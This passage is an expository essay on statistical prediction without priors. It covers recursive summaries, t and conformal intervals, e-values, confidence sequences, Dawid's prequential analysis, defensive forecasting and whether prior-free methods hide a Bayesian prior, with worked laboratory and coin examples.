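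A commenter, Corey, replied that this is an argument against such priors rather than against updating, since a Bayesian who fixes one prior before either experiment can take the data in any order. That logic is right, but the prior then can't depend on the experiment, and Lewis wanted uncertainty ranges that are valid as confidence intervals, which he thinks most scientists want. Analysts who choose default priors to get good coverage have to choose again when the evidence changes, so they can't update seamlessly either.

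### Carrying a summary forward

A frequentist can keep the data and recompute everything when a new observation arrives. Often a short summary is enough. For the normal model it consists of the number of measurements n, their average, and the sum of squared distances from the average, S. When a new measurement $x_n$ arrives, the laboratory updates the last two by

$$\bar x_n = \bar x_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - \bar x_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,(x_n - \bar x_{n-1})^2 .$$

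Both formulas correct the old value by an amount that depends on the forecast error. Engineers call this recursive estimation. The first formula also updates the estimate of the coin's θ, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

Suppose the laboratory's sixth measurement is 11.0. The old average was 10.1, so the error is 0.9. The new average is 10.1 + 0.9/6 = 10.25, and S rises from 2.40 to 2.40 + (5/6) × 0.81 = 3.075. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.784. With five degrees of freedom the cut-off is 2.571, so the interval for the seventh measurement is 10.25 ± 2.571 × 0.784 × √(1 + 1/6), or 8.07 to 12.43.

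| Measurements so far | Average | S | 95% interval for the next | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.750 | 0.845 | −4.55 to 24.05 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 9.767 | 0.847 | 6.53 to 13.00 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 10.125 | 2.388 | 6.95 to 13.30 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10.100 | 2.400 | 7.74 to 12.46 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 10.250 | 3.075 | 8.07 to 12.43 | |

Under the normal model, n, the average and S are together sufficient for μ and σ, so the laboratory loses nothing by discarding the measurements. Even a published confidence interval can carry this information. If the 95 per cent interval for μ from five measurements is 9.14 to 11.06, a reader can recover the average from its midpoint and the standard deviation from its width, and continue updating. A p-value without an estimate doesn't allow this.

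Short summaries of the data exist only for certain models. For many others, the analyst has to keep all the data. A Bayesian has a similar problem with those models, because no fixed set of numbers describes the posterior. The Bayesian has to store it approximately or recompute it from all the data.

### Successive predictions err independently

When a laboratory uses the t interval to forecast after every measurement, its successive errors are independent, even though the forecasts reuse the same growing sample. An unlucky start therefore doesn't make later errors more likely.

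The proof uses rescaled forecast errors,

$$w_k = \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}\,\big(X_k - \bar X_{k-1}\big), \qquad k = 2, 3, \ldots$$

In the normal model these are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The recursion for S shows that $S_n$ is the sum of the squares of $w_2$ to $w_n$, and the pivot for the next measurement becomes

$$T_n = \frac{w_{n+1}}{\sqrt{S_n/(n-1)}} .$$

The values $w_2, \ldots, w_n$ are the coordinates of a vector with squared length $S_n$. The earlier pivots are all ratios, so they depend only on the vector's direction. When the errors are independent and normal with equal variances, the direction is independent of the length. The new pivot depends only on the length and a new independent error, so it is independent of all the earlier pivots.

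Each successive 95 per cent prediction interval therefore misses with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Over 1,000 forecasts the laboratory should expect 50 misses, with a standard deviation of 6.9. Misses of successive confidence intervals for μ are not independent. The averages of the first 100 and the first 101 measurements have a correlation of 0.995, so when one interval misses μ the next usually does too.

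The guarantee applies to the whole run of forecasts. If the laboratory published only the forecasts with unusually short intervals, more than 5 per cent of those intervals would miss, because an interval is often short when s is too small.

Full conformal prediction has the same property without the normal model, if the method breaks ties at random. Given the first 20 observations as an unordered collection, exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be the twentieth. Once that one is removed, each of the remaining 19 is equally likely to be the nineteenth, whichever was removed. Repeating this argument back to the first observation shows that the ranks of new observations among those so far are independent of each other, and so are the errors. Split conformal prediction with a fixed calibration set lacks this property because all its forecasts share the same calibration errors.

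Data that drift are not exchangeable, so the argument fails for them. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the error rate as the forecasts come in. If α is the target and $\alpha_t$ the level used at step t, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level and widens the next interval. Adding up the steps shows that the total of all the differences between target and error equals the overall change in the level divided by γ. The level can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the average error has to approach α. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.05 and 1,000 forecasts, the share of misses is certain to lie between 3 and 7 per cent.

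That holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. The method achieves this partly by using the whole number line as its interval whenever the level falls below zero, so the error rate alone does not show that the forecasts were useful.

### Looking as often as one likes

Sequential methods also fix the problem of repeated looks at a parameter, and one way to understand them is through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets on each flip at odds that would be fair if the coin were fair, so a winning stake doubles. Before each flip, the gambler splits all the money between heads and tails according to Laplace's rule of succession. If the first three flips are heads, the rule puts 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 of the money on heads. The three wins multiply the money by 1, 4/3 and 3/2, so the gambler has £2.

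If the coin is fair, no betting strategy can make money on average. The expected fortune stays at £1, and the chance that the fortune ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The fortune is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value under the hypothesis being tested is at most 1. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The £2 is weak evidence that the coin is biased. Seven heads in a row would give £16 and eight would give £28.44, so after eight the gambler could reject fairness at the 5 per cent level, even without having planned when to stop.

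E-values from successive experiments can also be multiplied. If one laboratory has an e-value of 2 and a second gets 11 from new flips, their combined e-value is 2 × 11 = 22, which is enough to reject. The combined e-value stays valid even if the second laboratory ran its experiment only because the first result looked promising. Multiplying p-values does not guarantee this. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen develop this use of e-values in *Safe Testing* (2024).

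The gambler can play the same game against every possible value of θ at once, each at odds that would be fair if that value were true. After three heads the fortune against a given θ is 1/(4θ³). It has reached £20 for every θ below 0.232, so those values are excluded and the range from 0.232 to 1 remains. This range is one interval in a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has a 95 per cent chance of all containing the true parameter. If exactly three flips had been planned, an ordinary 95 per cent interval would run from 0.292 to 1.

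For a normal mean with σ = 1, one standard confidence sequence extends

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(n+1)\,\big(\ln(n+1) + \ln 400\big)}$$

on each side of the average. The table compares it with the usual interval, which is valid at one planned sample size.

| Measurements | Planned sample size | Every sample size at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.88 | ±1.37 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.33 |
| 10,000 | ±0.020 | ±0.039 |

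Being able to look at the data at any time makes the interval more than 50% wider, and nearly twice as wide by 10,000 measurements. Steven Howard, Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct similar intervals without assuming a normal model.

Ian Smith, a reader of Statistical Thinking, raised methods of this kind with Harrell. He cited Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945, which rejects a hypothesis when the likelihood of a rival is 1/α times as high, and pointed out that the Janssen trial of a COVID-19 vaccine had used it at least in part. He added that the Bayesian posterior density divided by the prior density, both at the hypothesised value, works as a p-value that is valid at any time. For the three heads this ratio is 0.5 at θ = 1/2, the inverse of the gambler's £2. Harrell replied that Wald's test seemed conservative,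 that it would not extend easily to trials with several outcomes, and that frequentists rarely use it in randomised studies. He found confidence sequences "interesting and different from anything I've seen to date".

These replies concern convenience and custom, but the deeper disagreement is about what the error rate should average over. Suppose a Bayesian with a flat prior keeps measuring until the posterior probability that μ exceeds 10 passes 95 per cent. If μ is exactly 10, this is certain to happen eventually. Harrell answered that fixing μ at one value in a simulation amounts to using a prior concentrated on that value, and that a Bayesian who used this prior would not be misled. If values of μ really come from the Bayesian's prior, the posterior is right on average at any stopping time. Stephen Martin, another commenter, doubted that the true parameter comes from any distribution.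 The guarantee of a confidence sequence holds for each value of μ separately, so the sequence has to be wider.

### What a frequentist gives up

From one joint posterior for μ and σ, a Bayesian can compute the chance that the next reading exceeds 12, a range for the average of the next ten, and a range for the ratio of μ to σ. A frequentist usually needs a different pivot for each question, and for some questions no pivot exists. Even the fiducial distribution for the normal model, which equals a posterior, gives intervals with the wrong coverage for some functions of the parameters. Wilkinson (1977) accepted this in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, arguing that probabilities derived from observations are inherently "noncoherent", so that no single distribution over the parameters can represent everything they imply.

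Forecasts based on ranks face a stricter limit. Bruno de Finetti proved that if successive forecasts are conditional probabilities from one ordinary probability law, and that law treats an endless sequence as exchangeable, they are the forecasts of a Bayesian with some prior over distributions. No ordinary prior produces the forecasts from Hill's assumption, and Datta and colleagues prove the same for conformal forecasts based only on past values of the quantity. Someone who treated such forecasts as their beliefs could face an infinite collection of bets that are each acceptable but together certain to lose. This matters less to a laboratory that only wants intervals with a known error rate, because it is not making those bets, than to a controller that plans many steps ahead and needs each forecast to follow from the last.

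The other loss is outside information, though a frequentist can often include it if it comes as data. Suppose the laboratory once took 21 measurements of a different object with the same instrument, with a standard deviation of 0.70. If σ is the same for both objects, the frequentist can add the old sum of squares, 9.8, to the new one. The total of 12.2 with 24 degrees of freedom gives a pooled standard deviation of 0.71, and the interval for the sixth measurement narrows from 7.74–12.46 to 8.49–11.71.

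An engineer's opinion that the true value is probably near 10 has no such place in the calculation. Matloff considers this an advantage in medical research, where he thinks a prior drawn from earlier data is acceptable but one drawn from "feelings" is not. Harrell's example of what a prior can add is the knowledge that no living patient enrolled in a trial could have a blood pressure below about 30 mmHg. A frequentist can also rule out impossible values by restricting the parameter's range. It is harder for a frequentist to use the knowledge that some possible values are much less plausible than others.

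## How good are forecasts made by re-estimating after every observation?

A forecaster without a prior can re-estimate the parameters after each observation and forecast the next one from the new estimates. We can use the forecasts themselves to judge how well this replaces Bayesian updating. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) proposed assessing statistical methods by their successive one-step-ahead forecasts, and called this approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" (or "probabilistic") and "sequential".

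### Judging a method by its record

The procedure is a loop.

1. Forecast the next value from the data so far.
2. Observe the value.
3. Add the forecast's log loss to a running total.
4. Re-estimate the parameters and return to step 1.

No observation contributes to its own forecast, so a method gains nothing by fitting the noise in the values that test it. Cross-validation shares this advantage because it predicts each observation from all the others. However, the tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* points out that any two observations can help to forecast each other in cross-validation. In the prequential loop, only earlier observations influence later forecasts.

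Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, require that an assessment depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. Most significance tests break this rule, because a p-value also depends on the probabilities of data that never occurred. But some tests use only the forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rained on 42. That is 12 more days than the expected 30. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 4.6, so the excess is 2.6 standard deviations. A standard normal variable is at least this far from zero about 0.9 per cent of the time. In large samples this comparison is valid whatever joint distribution the forecaster had in mind.

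Berti, Dreassi and colleagues cite a theorem that a rule giving a full distribution for the next value after every possible past defines exactly one joint distribution for the whole series. A forecaster who re-estimates by a fixed rule therefore has a joint distribution, even without a prior. However, a forecasting record covers only the one series that occurred, and Datta and colleagues note that good calibration on that series does not by itself supply a coherent joint distribution to update.

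### Plug-in and Bayesian systems side by side

Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* describes two main ways to turn a model into a forecasting system. The plug-in system uses the latest estimate as if it were the true parameter, and the Bayesian system averages the model's forecasts over the latest posterior.

Suppose the laboratory knows that σ is 1 and starts forecasting after its first measurement, 9.1. The plug-in forecast is a normal distribution centred on the average so far, with variance 1. The Bayesian forecast from a flat prior has the same centre, but its variance is 1 + 1/n after n measurements.

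| Forecast of | Average so far | Observed value | Plug-in log loss | Bayesian log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd measurement | 9.10 | 10.4 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| 3rd | 9.75 | 9.8 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 4th | 9.77 | 11.2 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| 5th | 10.13 | 10.0 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Total | | | 5.56 | 5.68 |

The plug-in system does slightly better here because its curve is narrower and these measurements are closer together than expected for σ = 1. If σ really is 1, the Bayesian system does better on average, by a total of 0.24 over four such forecasts.

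Adding the logarithms of densities gives the logarithm of their product, so a system's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the joint density it gave to the whole series. The difference between two totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If a gambler starts with £1 and backs one system's forecasts at the odds set by the other's, the gambler's fortune is e raised to the difference in total loss. After three heads, Laplace's rule has a total loss of ln 4 and the forecast that the coin is fair has 3 ln 2. The difference is ln 2, which gives the £2 that the gambler won by betting on Laplace's rule. The plug-in system's lead of 0.12 in the table would turn £1 into only £1.13.

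The total plug-in loss depends on the order of the data. If the same five measurements had arrived in increasing order, the plug-in loss would have been 5.31, but the Bayesian loss would still have been 5.68. This dependence is awkward when the data have no natural order. Jorma Rissanen, who independently arrived at the same scheme while working on data compression, suggested using the order that gives the smallest total loss.

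### How close the plug-in record stays

Dawid's main result concerns long-run total loss. He calls a system prequentially efficient if its total loss never exceeds any rival's by more than a bounded amount. This must hold with probability 1 when the data come from the model, for almost every parameter value. A Bayesian system is efficient if its prior density is positive everywhere. A plug-in system is efficient if its estimator is efficient in Fisher's sense, meaning its variance is as small as possible in large samples. Skouras and Dawid (1999) study the plug-in case in *On efficient probability forecasting systems*.

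For the Bayesian half of the result, suppose the gambler backs a rival's forecasts at the Bayesian's odds. These bets are fair under the Bayesian's own joint distribution, so under that distribution the chance that the £1 ever grows to £C is at most 1/C, and the chance that it grows without limit is zero. The Bayesian's joint distribution is an average of the model's distributions, weighted by the prior, so the average chance of unlimited growth can be zero only if that chance is zero for almost every parameter value.

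"Almost every" allows exceptions. If the coin is exactly fair, a rival who always gives heads a probability of one half beats every learner. Laplace's rule has lost 2.1 more than this rival after 50 heads in 100 flips, and 4.4 more after 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips. The gap keeps growing, but only when θ is exactly one half.

The condition on the estimator matters too. The sample median is a reasonable estimate of a normal mean, but in large samples its variance is π/2 times that of the average. A forecaster who plugs in the median falls behind one who plugs in the average by about 0.29 ln n, and this gap grows without limit as n increases.

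The result shows that, in the long run, a forecaster with a correct model loses only a bounded amount by not averaging over a prior. It doesn't give the size of the bound, which can depend on the rival forecaster, the parameter and the particular data. The loss can still be large in a sample of five.

### The price of learning a parameter

All efficient systems lose to a forecaster who knows the true parameter. With σ known, the plug-in forecast made after i measurements has an average extra loss of 1/(2i), as we found earlier, and the Bayesian one has ½ ln(1 + 1/i). The totals after n measurements, counting from the second, are

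$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 \ln n .$$

| Measurements | Plug-in | Bayesian (flat prior) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 2.30 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 4.89 | 4.61 | 0.29 |

Both totals grow without limit, but the difference between them settles at 0.29.

For a model with k parameters, both systems have a total extra loss of about (k/2) ln n, plus a bounded amount. This is because each estimated parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the average loss of the next forecast, and the sum of 1/n grows like ln n. For the laboratory's t curve, which allows for two unknown parameters, the extra loss after twenty measurements was 0.051, close to 2/(2 × 20) = 0.05.

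Rissanen proved that, whatever the forecasting rule, the average extra loss is at least about (k/2) ln n for almost every parameter value. Many statisticians therefore treat (k/2) ln n as a fair penalty for adding parameters to a model. Suppose one laboratory always forecasts with a mean of 10, while another estimates the mean from its data. After 100 measurements, estimating the mean has added about 2.3 to the second laboratory's total loss. The first laboratory's extra loss is about (μ − 10)²/2 per forecast, so estimating the mean is better if μ is more than about 0.2 away from 10. Dawid points out that the running total of losses penalises both models that are too simple and models that are too complicated, without a separate correction for either.

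### Good forecasts from estimates that miss the truth

Forecasts can become accurate even when the estimates behind them do not. Dawid's example is a series of normal variables with mean μ and standard deviation σ, in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. Such a series could arise if a laboratory resets its instrument's zero imperfectly each morning. All the day's readings then share one error, with variance ρσ², and each reading also has its own error, with variance (1 − ρ)σ².

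Suppose μ = 10, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and today's shared error is +0.7. As the laboratory takes more readings today, their average approaches 10.7 instead of 10, and their standard deviation approaches 0.71 instead of 1. If negative values are excluded, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ρ is always 0 instead of 0.5, because the laboratory cannot detect the shared error from a single day's readings. More readings from the same day do not correct any of these three estimates.

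A forecaster who knew μ, σ and ρ would forecast the next reading with a normal curve whose mean and variance are

$$\bar x + \frac{(1-\rho)(\mu - \bar x)}{n\rho + 1 - \rho} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\rho)\sigma^2 + \frac{\rho(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n\rho + 1 - \rho} .$$

As n grows, the fractions shrink to zero, so the informed forecast's mean approaches the average so far and its variance approaches (1 − ρ)σ². The plug-in forecast approaches the same values. If the average is 10.7 after five readings, the informed forecast has mean 10.58 and standard deviation 0.76. After a hundred readings with that average, it has mean 10.69 and standard deviation 0.71, almost the same as the plug-in forecast.

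The next reading today depends on today's zero, which we can learn from the data. More generally, according to *Asymptotics of Predictive Distributions*, when data are exchangeable but not independent, the proportions in the sample need not approach the distribution of a single observation, but under some assumptions they are a reasonable estimate of the predictive distribution.

This success is limited to readings taken on the same day. After a long run of readings today, the plug-in 95 per cent interval extends 1.39 either side of today's average, but it would contain a reading taken on another day, after a new reset, only about 74 per cent of the time.

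### The cost of a zero

After three heads, the plug-in forecast gives tails a probability of zero. If the next toss is tails, the total logarithmic loss becomes infinite, and no later success can reduce it. Efficient plug-in systems therefore need some adjustment at the start.

One remedy is the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, named after two information theorists who published it in 1981. It adds half a head and half a tail to the counts, so after h heads in n flips it gives heads a probability of

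$$\frac{h + \frac12}{n+1} .$$

Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, use a more general version that adds a "fake initial outcome" to the data before estimating. They also mention the cruder remedy of forecasting one half until both heads and tails have appeared. The table gives the probability each rule assigned to what happened when the coin landed heads, heads, heads, tails.

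| Flip | Plug-in | Half-counts | Laplace's rule | One half until both appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads | 1 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 0 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Total log loss | infinite | 3.24 | 3.00 | 2.77 |

(The plug-in rule has no estimate before the first flip, so the table starts it at one half.)

The half-count rule loses more than Laplace's here because a run of heads raises its forecast faster. Over longer runs this often helps. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, the half-count rule loses 2.9 and Laplace's rule loses 4.6. If 50 of the 100 flips are heads, the best fixed forecast is one half, and the half-count rule loses 2.5 more than that forecast while Laplace's rule loses 2.1 more. Over n flips, the half-count rule loses at most ½ ln n + ln 2 more than the best fixed θ chosen after seeing the flips,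 which is 3.0 for 100 flips. Its forecasts also match those of a Bayesian with a particular prior.

A gambler who bets everything on heads because the forecast gives tails zero probability also loses everything if the coin lands tails. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) presents a method for comparing survival times in two groups while the data are still coming in. The method avoids zero forecasts by adding one virtual observation for each group to the data used for its plug-in estimate. Its error guarantee holds whether the bets come from plug-in forecasts or from Bayesian forecasts with any prior.

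### When the model is wrong

The bounded gap between the two systems depends on the model being right. In 2005 Grünwald and de Rooij worked out what happens otherwise for exponential families with one parameter, such as the Poisson and the normal with known σ. They compare each system's total loss with that of the best member of the model. For independent draws from a single distribution, and under conditions on its moments, the plug-in cost is about

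$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{\text{actual variance}}{\text{variance the best member implies}} \cdot \ln n ,$$

while the Bayesian cost is still about ½ ln n.

The normal model shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the laboratory assumes that σ is 1 when the actual variance is V. After n measurements, the plug-in forecast's average extra loss is V/(2n), because the sample average has variance V/n. The Bayesian curve has variance 1 + 1/n, and the forecast error has variance V(1 + 1/n). Dividing the squared error by the curve's variance cancels the factor 1 + 1/n, so the average extra loss is ½ ln(1 + 1/n), whatever V is.

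If the true σ is 1.5, having to learn the mean over 1,000 measurements adds about 7.8 to the plug-in system's total loss and 3.5 to the Bayesian system's. As in the comparison with the bootstrap, this difference is small next to the loss from assuming the wrong σ, which is about 220 for either system.

The plug-in system can also do better. If every count in a series is 4, a plug-in Poisson forecaster estimates the mean correctly after one observation and loses nothing more by having to learn it. The formula also gives zero, because the actual variance is zero.

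The effect does more harm when forecasters use total loss to choose between models. Suppose counts come from a Poisson distribution with mean and variance 4, and the rival model is the geometric distribution, which has variance 20 at that mean. Over 100 counts, learning the mean by re-estimation adds about 2.3 to the Poisson model's total loss but only 0.5 to the geometric model's, which gives the wrong model an advantage of 1.8. The evidence against the geometric model grows in proportion to the number of counts and eventually outweighs this advantage, but in small samples the bias can determine which model is chosen. In experiments with these two families, Grünwald and de Rooij found that the error rate of such choices fell more slowly as the sample grew than when the totals came from Bayesian forecasts.

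A better estimator does not solve the problem. In *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010) proved that for common one-parameter exponential families, every rule that forecasts with a member of the model can have the larger loss when the model is wrong. The coin model is the exception, because any sequence of independent flips with a constant chance of heads fits it.

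Their repair steps slightly outside the model. It multiplies the fitted density by

$$\frac{1 + z^2/(2n)}{1 + 1/(2n)} ,$$

where z is the distance from the estimated mean in units of the fitted standard deviation. With five measurements, this lowers a normal curve by 9 per cent at its centre and raises it by 27 per cent two standard deviations away. The cost returns to about ½ ln n even when the model is wrong, and the forecast is about as easy to compute as the plug-in one. Kotlowski, Grünwald and de Rooij (2010), in *Following the Flattened Leader*, extended the idea to several parameters. Their simulations showed a major improvement in choosing between models.

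### Competing with a set of forecasters

A forecaster can aim to do nearly as well as the best of several forecasters, whatever the data are, without assuming a true model. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best forecaster in hindsight.

A simple method for log loss starts by giving each of N forecasters a weight of 1/N and forecasts with the weighted average. After each observation, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The joint probability it gives the whole series is the average of the N forecasters' joint probabilities, which is at least 1/N of the largest, so its regret is at most ln N. With twenty forecasters, the total regret is at most about 3.0, however many observations there are.

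Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another always gives 0.9. After three heads their weights are 0.15 and 0.85, so the next combined forecast is 0.84. The combined forecasts have a total loss of 0.85 over the three tosses, compared with 0.32 for the better forecaster, so the regret is 0.53. The regret can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. A Bayesian who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would do the same arithmetic, but the bound holds even if both are wrong.

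Following whichever forecaster has done best so far can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster always predicts heads and the other tails, with ties going to heads. If the flips alternate, starting with tails, this strategy is wrong every time, while each forecaster is right half the time. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2014) report in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that following the leader has constant regret on random data but performs poorly in the worst case. Their algorithm, FlipFlop, provably combines the strengths of following the leader and hedging.

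A small regret only means that the forecasts are about as good as the best competitor's. If all twenty forecasters are poor, the combination will probably be poor too.

### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and Glenn Shafer start from tests of forecasts instead of from forecasters. *Defensive Forecasting*, their paper with Takemura, describes a game with three players. A forecaster announces a probability p of rain. A sceptic then chooses a stake S and bets at those odds, winning S × (1 − p) if it rains and losing S × p if it stays dry. A negative S is a bet on dry weather. A third player decides the weather and may try to make the forecaster look bad.

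The sceptic must reveal the stake S(p) before the forecaster chooses the forecast p. The stake can depend on p, but it must change continuously with p. The forecaster can then prevent the sceptic from ever making money.

- If S(p) is positive for every p, announce 1. The bet on rain cannot win anything at that price.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, announce 0. The bet on dry weather cannot win anything either.
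- Otherwise S(p) is zero for some p, so announce that p, and the sceptic has no money at stake.

This becomes a forecasting method when the sceptic's strategy would make money from badly calibrated forecasts. One such strategy uses the stake

$$S(p) = \sum_i e^{-C(p - p_i)^2}\,(y_i - p_i) ,$$

where $p_i$ are the past forecasts, $y_i$ is 1 for rain and 0 for dry, and C is a large constant. The sum gives most weight to days with forecasts near p, so it shows whether it rained more or less often than forecast on those days. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, summarises the resulting rule as choosing the probability at which calibration has been best so far.

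This is consistent with Oakes's proof that, for any forecaster, some weather defeats it, because the game restricts the sceptic's bets. In a similar example from Dawid, it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. A sceptic could profit by betting on rain below one half and on dry weather otherwise, but that stake jumps at one half, and the game forbids jumps. Against this weather, defensive forecasts settle close to one half, and Vovk and colleagues argue that an observer who measures forecasts with finite precision could not detect the miscalibration. A forecaster who adds a little randomness can also pass the stricter test that allows jumps. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the continuous version essentially to Levin and the randomised one to Foster and Vohra.

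Vovk and colleagues compared their method, defensive forecasting, with Laplace's rule on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts dropped fairly quickly when the zeros began, whereas Laplace's rule would still put the probability of a one at about 25 per cent after all the zeros. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose but paused around one half.

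Calibration is a weak requirement on its own, as *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows with a simple rule. The rule first forecasts 0, then always forecasts with certainty that the next result will be the same as the last. After T results, its average forecast differs from the actual frequency by at most 1/T, but its log loss becomes infinite the first time the result changes. The sceptic's strategy above has the same weakness in the coin example. If the first forecast is one half, a head on the first flip makes S(p) positive for every p, so the next forecast of heads is 1. It stays at 1 after the second and third heads, so a tail on the fourth flip makes the log loss infinite. Forecasts that pass the sceptic's test can therefore still be poor by Dawid's measure.

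The method also needs a sequence of similar cases. Shafer argues that once people agree on which past cases a new one belongs with, defensive forecasting can give valid probabilities without assuming a model. If no single sequence stands out, he thinks people have to go outside probability theory to weigh the evidence.

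## Do prior-free predictions contain a hidden prior?

The half-count rule gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a particular prior, and the t interval also matches a Bayesian interval. Many Bayesians conclude from such matches that anyone who chooses a prediction method has chosen a prior, written down or not, and that a method that predicts well must be Bayesian under some prior. A commenter on the essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* states the principle that whenever a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. One way to test this claim is to look for a prior in each method.

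### Methods that match a prior exactly

A Bayesian analysis of the five measurements can start from the prior density 1/σ, which treats all values of μ, and all values of ln σ, as equally likely. In the posterior, the sum of squares S divided by σ² has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal variables). Given σ, the mean μ is normal around the average with variance σ²/n. Adding the scatter of the next measurement gives a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), and averaging over σ gives Fisher's t curve.

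The frequentist derivation uses the same two distributions. The frequentist treats S as varying from sample to sample and σ as fixed, while the Bayesian treats S as known and σ as uncertain. The ratio S/σ² has the same distribution either way, so the intervals agree. Tian and colleagues prove that the prior 1/σ gives prediction bounds with exact coverage in every location-scale family, if the data are complete or the test stopped after a fixed number of failures.

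However, matching a Bayesian prediction does not guarantee good coverage. The prior 1/σ² gives a t curve with five degrees of freedom, the same curve that predictive likelihood gave by maximising over μ and σ. The 95 per cent interval from this curve contains the future observation only 91.7 per cent of the time.

For the coin, the usual priors are the Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and it works as if the forecaster had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n flips, the forecast probability of heads is

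$$\frac{h + a}{n + a + b}.$$

| Method | Matching prior | Forecast of heads | After three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, and Hinkley's predictive likelihood | Beta(1, 1) | (h + 1)/(n + 2) | 80% |
| Half-count rule, and fiducial with a random choice of solution | Beta(½, ½) | (h + ½)/(n + 1) | 87.5% |
| Plug-in | Beta(0, 0), as a limit | h/n | 100% |
| Thatcher's lower limit | Beta(0, 1) | h/(n + 1) | 75% |
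| Thatcher's upper limit | Beta(1, 0), as a limit after three heads | (h + 1)/(n + 1) | 100% |

In the plug-in row, the matching prior is one that few people would hold about a coin. Someone with a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior would give the first two flips a 99 per cent chance of landing the same way. As both parameters shrink to zero, this becomes near certainty that the coin always lands the same way, which is why the plug-in forecast gives tails no chance after three heads.

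The fiducial forecast for the next flip agrees with the half-count rule after every possible record, but the two methods disagree about the next two flips. After one head, the half-count Bayesian gives two more heads a probability of 62.5 per cent, and the fiducial distribution gives 61.1 per cent. So someone who recomputes the fiducial forecast after every flip makes the same next-flip forecasts as a Bayesian with the half-count prior, although the fiducial distribution is not a posterior from that prior.

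Thatcher compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian prediction limits for counts in 1964. His lower limit corresponds to the prior 1/θ. After three heads in three flips, that prior gives the posterior 3θ², and the probability of at most y heads in the next ten flips is $\binom{y+3}{3}/286$. For y from 0 to 3 this is 0.35, 1.4, 3.5 and 7.0 per cent, which matches the hypergeometric calculation. The upper limit corresponds to a different prior, 1/(1 − θ). Someone who treated both limits as statements of belief would need two priors, one favouring tails and the other favouring heads.

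All these priors except Beta(1, 1) and Beta(½, ½) are improper, meaning that the area under them is infinite. An improper prior is not a probability distribution, and its posterior is a probability distribution only if the data are informative enough. The prior 1/σ gives infinitely more weight to values of μ outside any finite range than to values inside it, which doesn't match what anyone in a laboratory believes.

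### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti showed in the 1930s that a whole class of forecasters must have a prior, even if they never thought of one. Holmes and Walker (2023), in *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales*, explain how this comes about. Multiplying a forecaster's successive probabilities gives a joint probability for any series. Suppose that the joint probability never depends on the order of the observations, however long the series is. Then for a coin there must be a distribution Π over θ such that

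$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} \theta^{x_i}(1-\theta)^{1-x_i}\; \Pi(d\theta),$$

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This Π is the prior. Edwin Hewitt and L. J. Savage extended the theorem to other kinds of observation in 1955, and for these the prior is a distribution over whole probability distributions.

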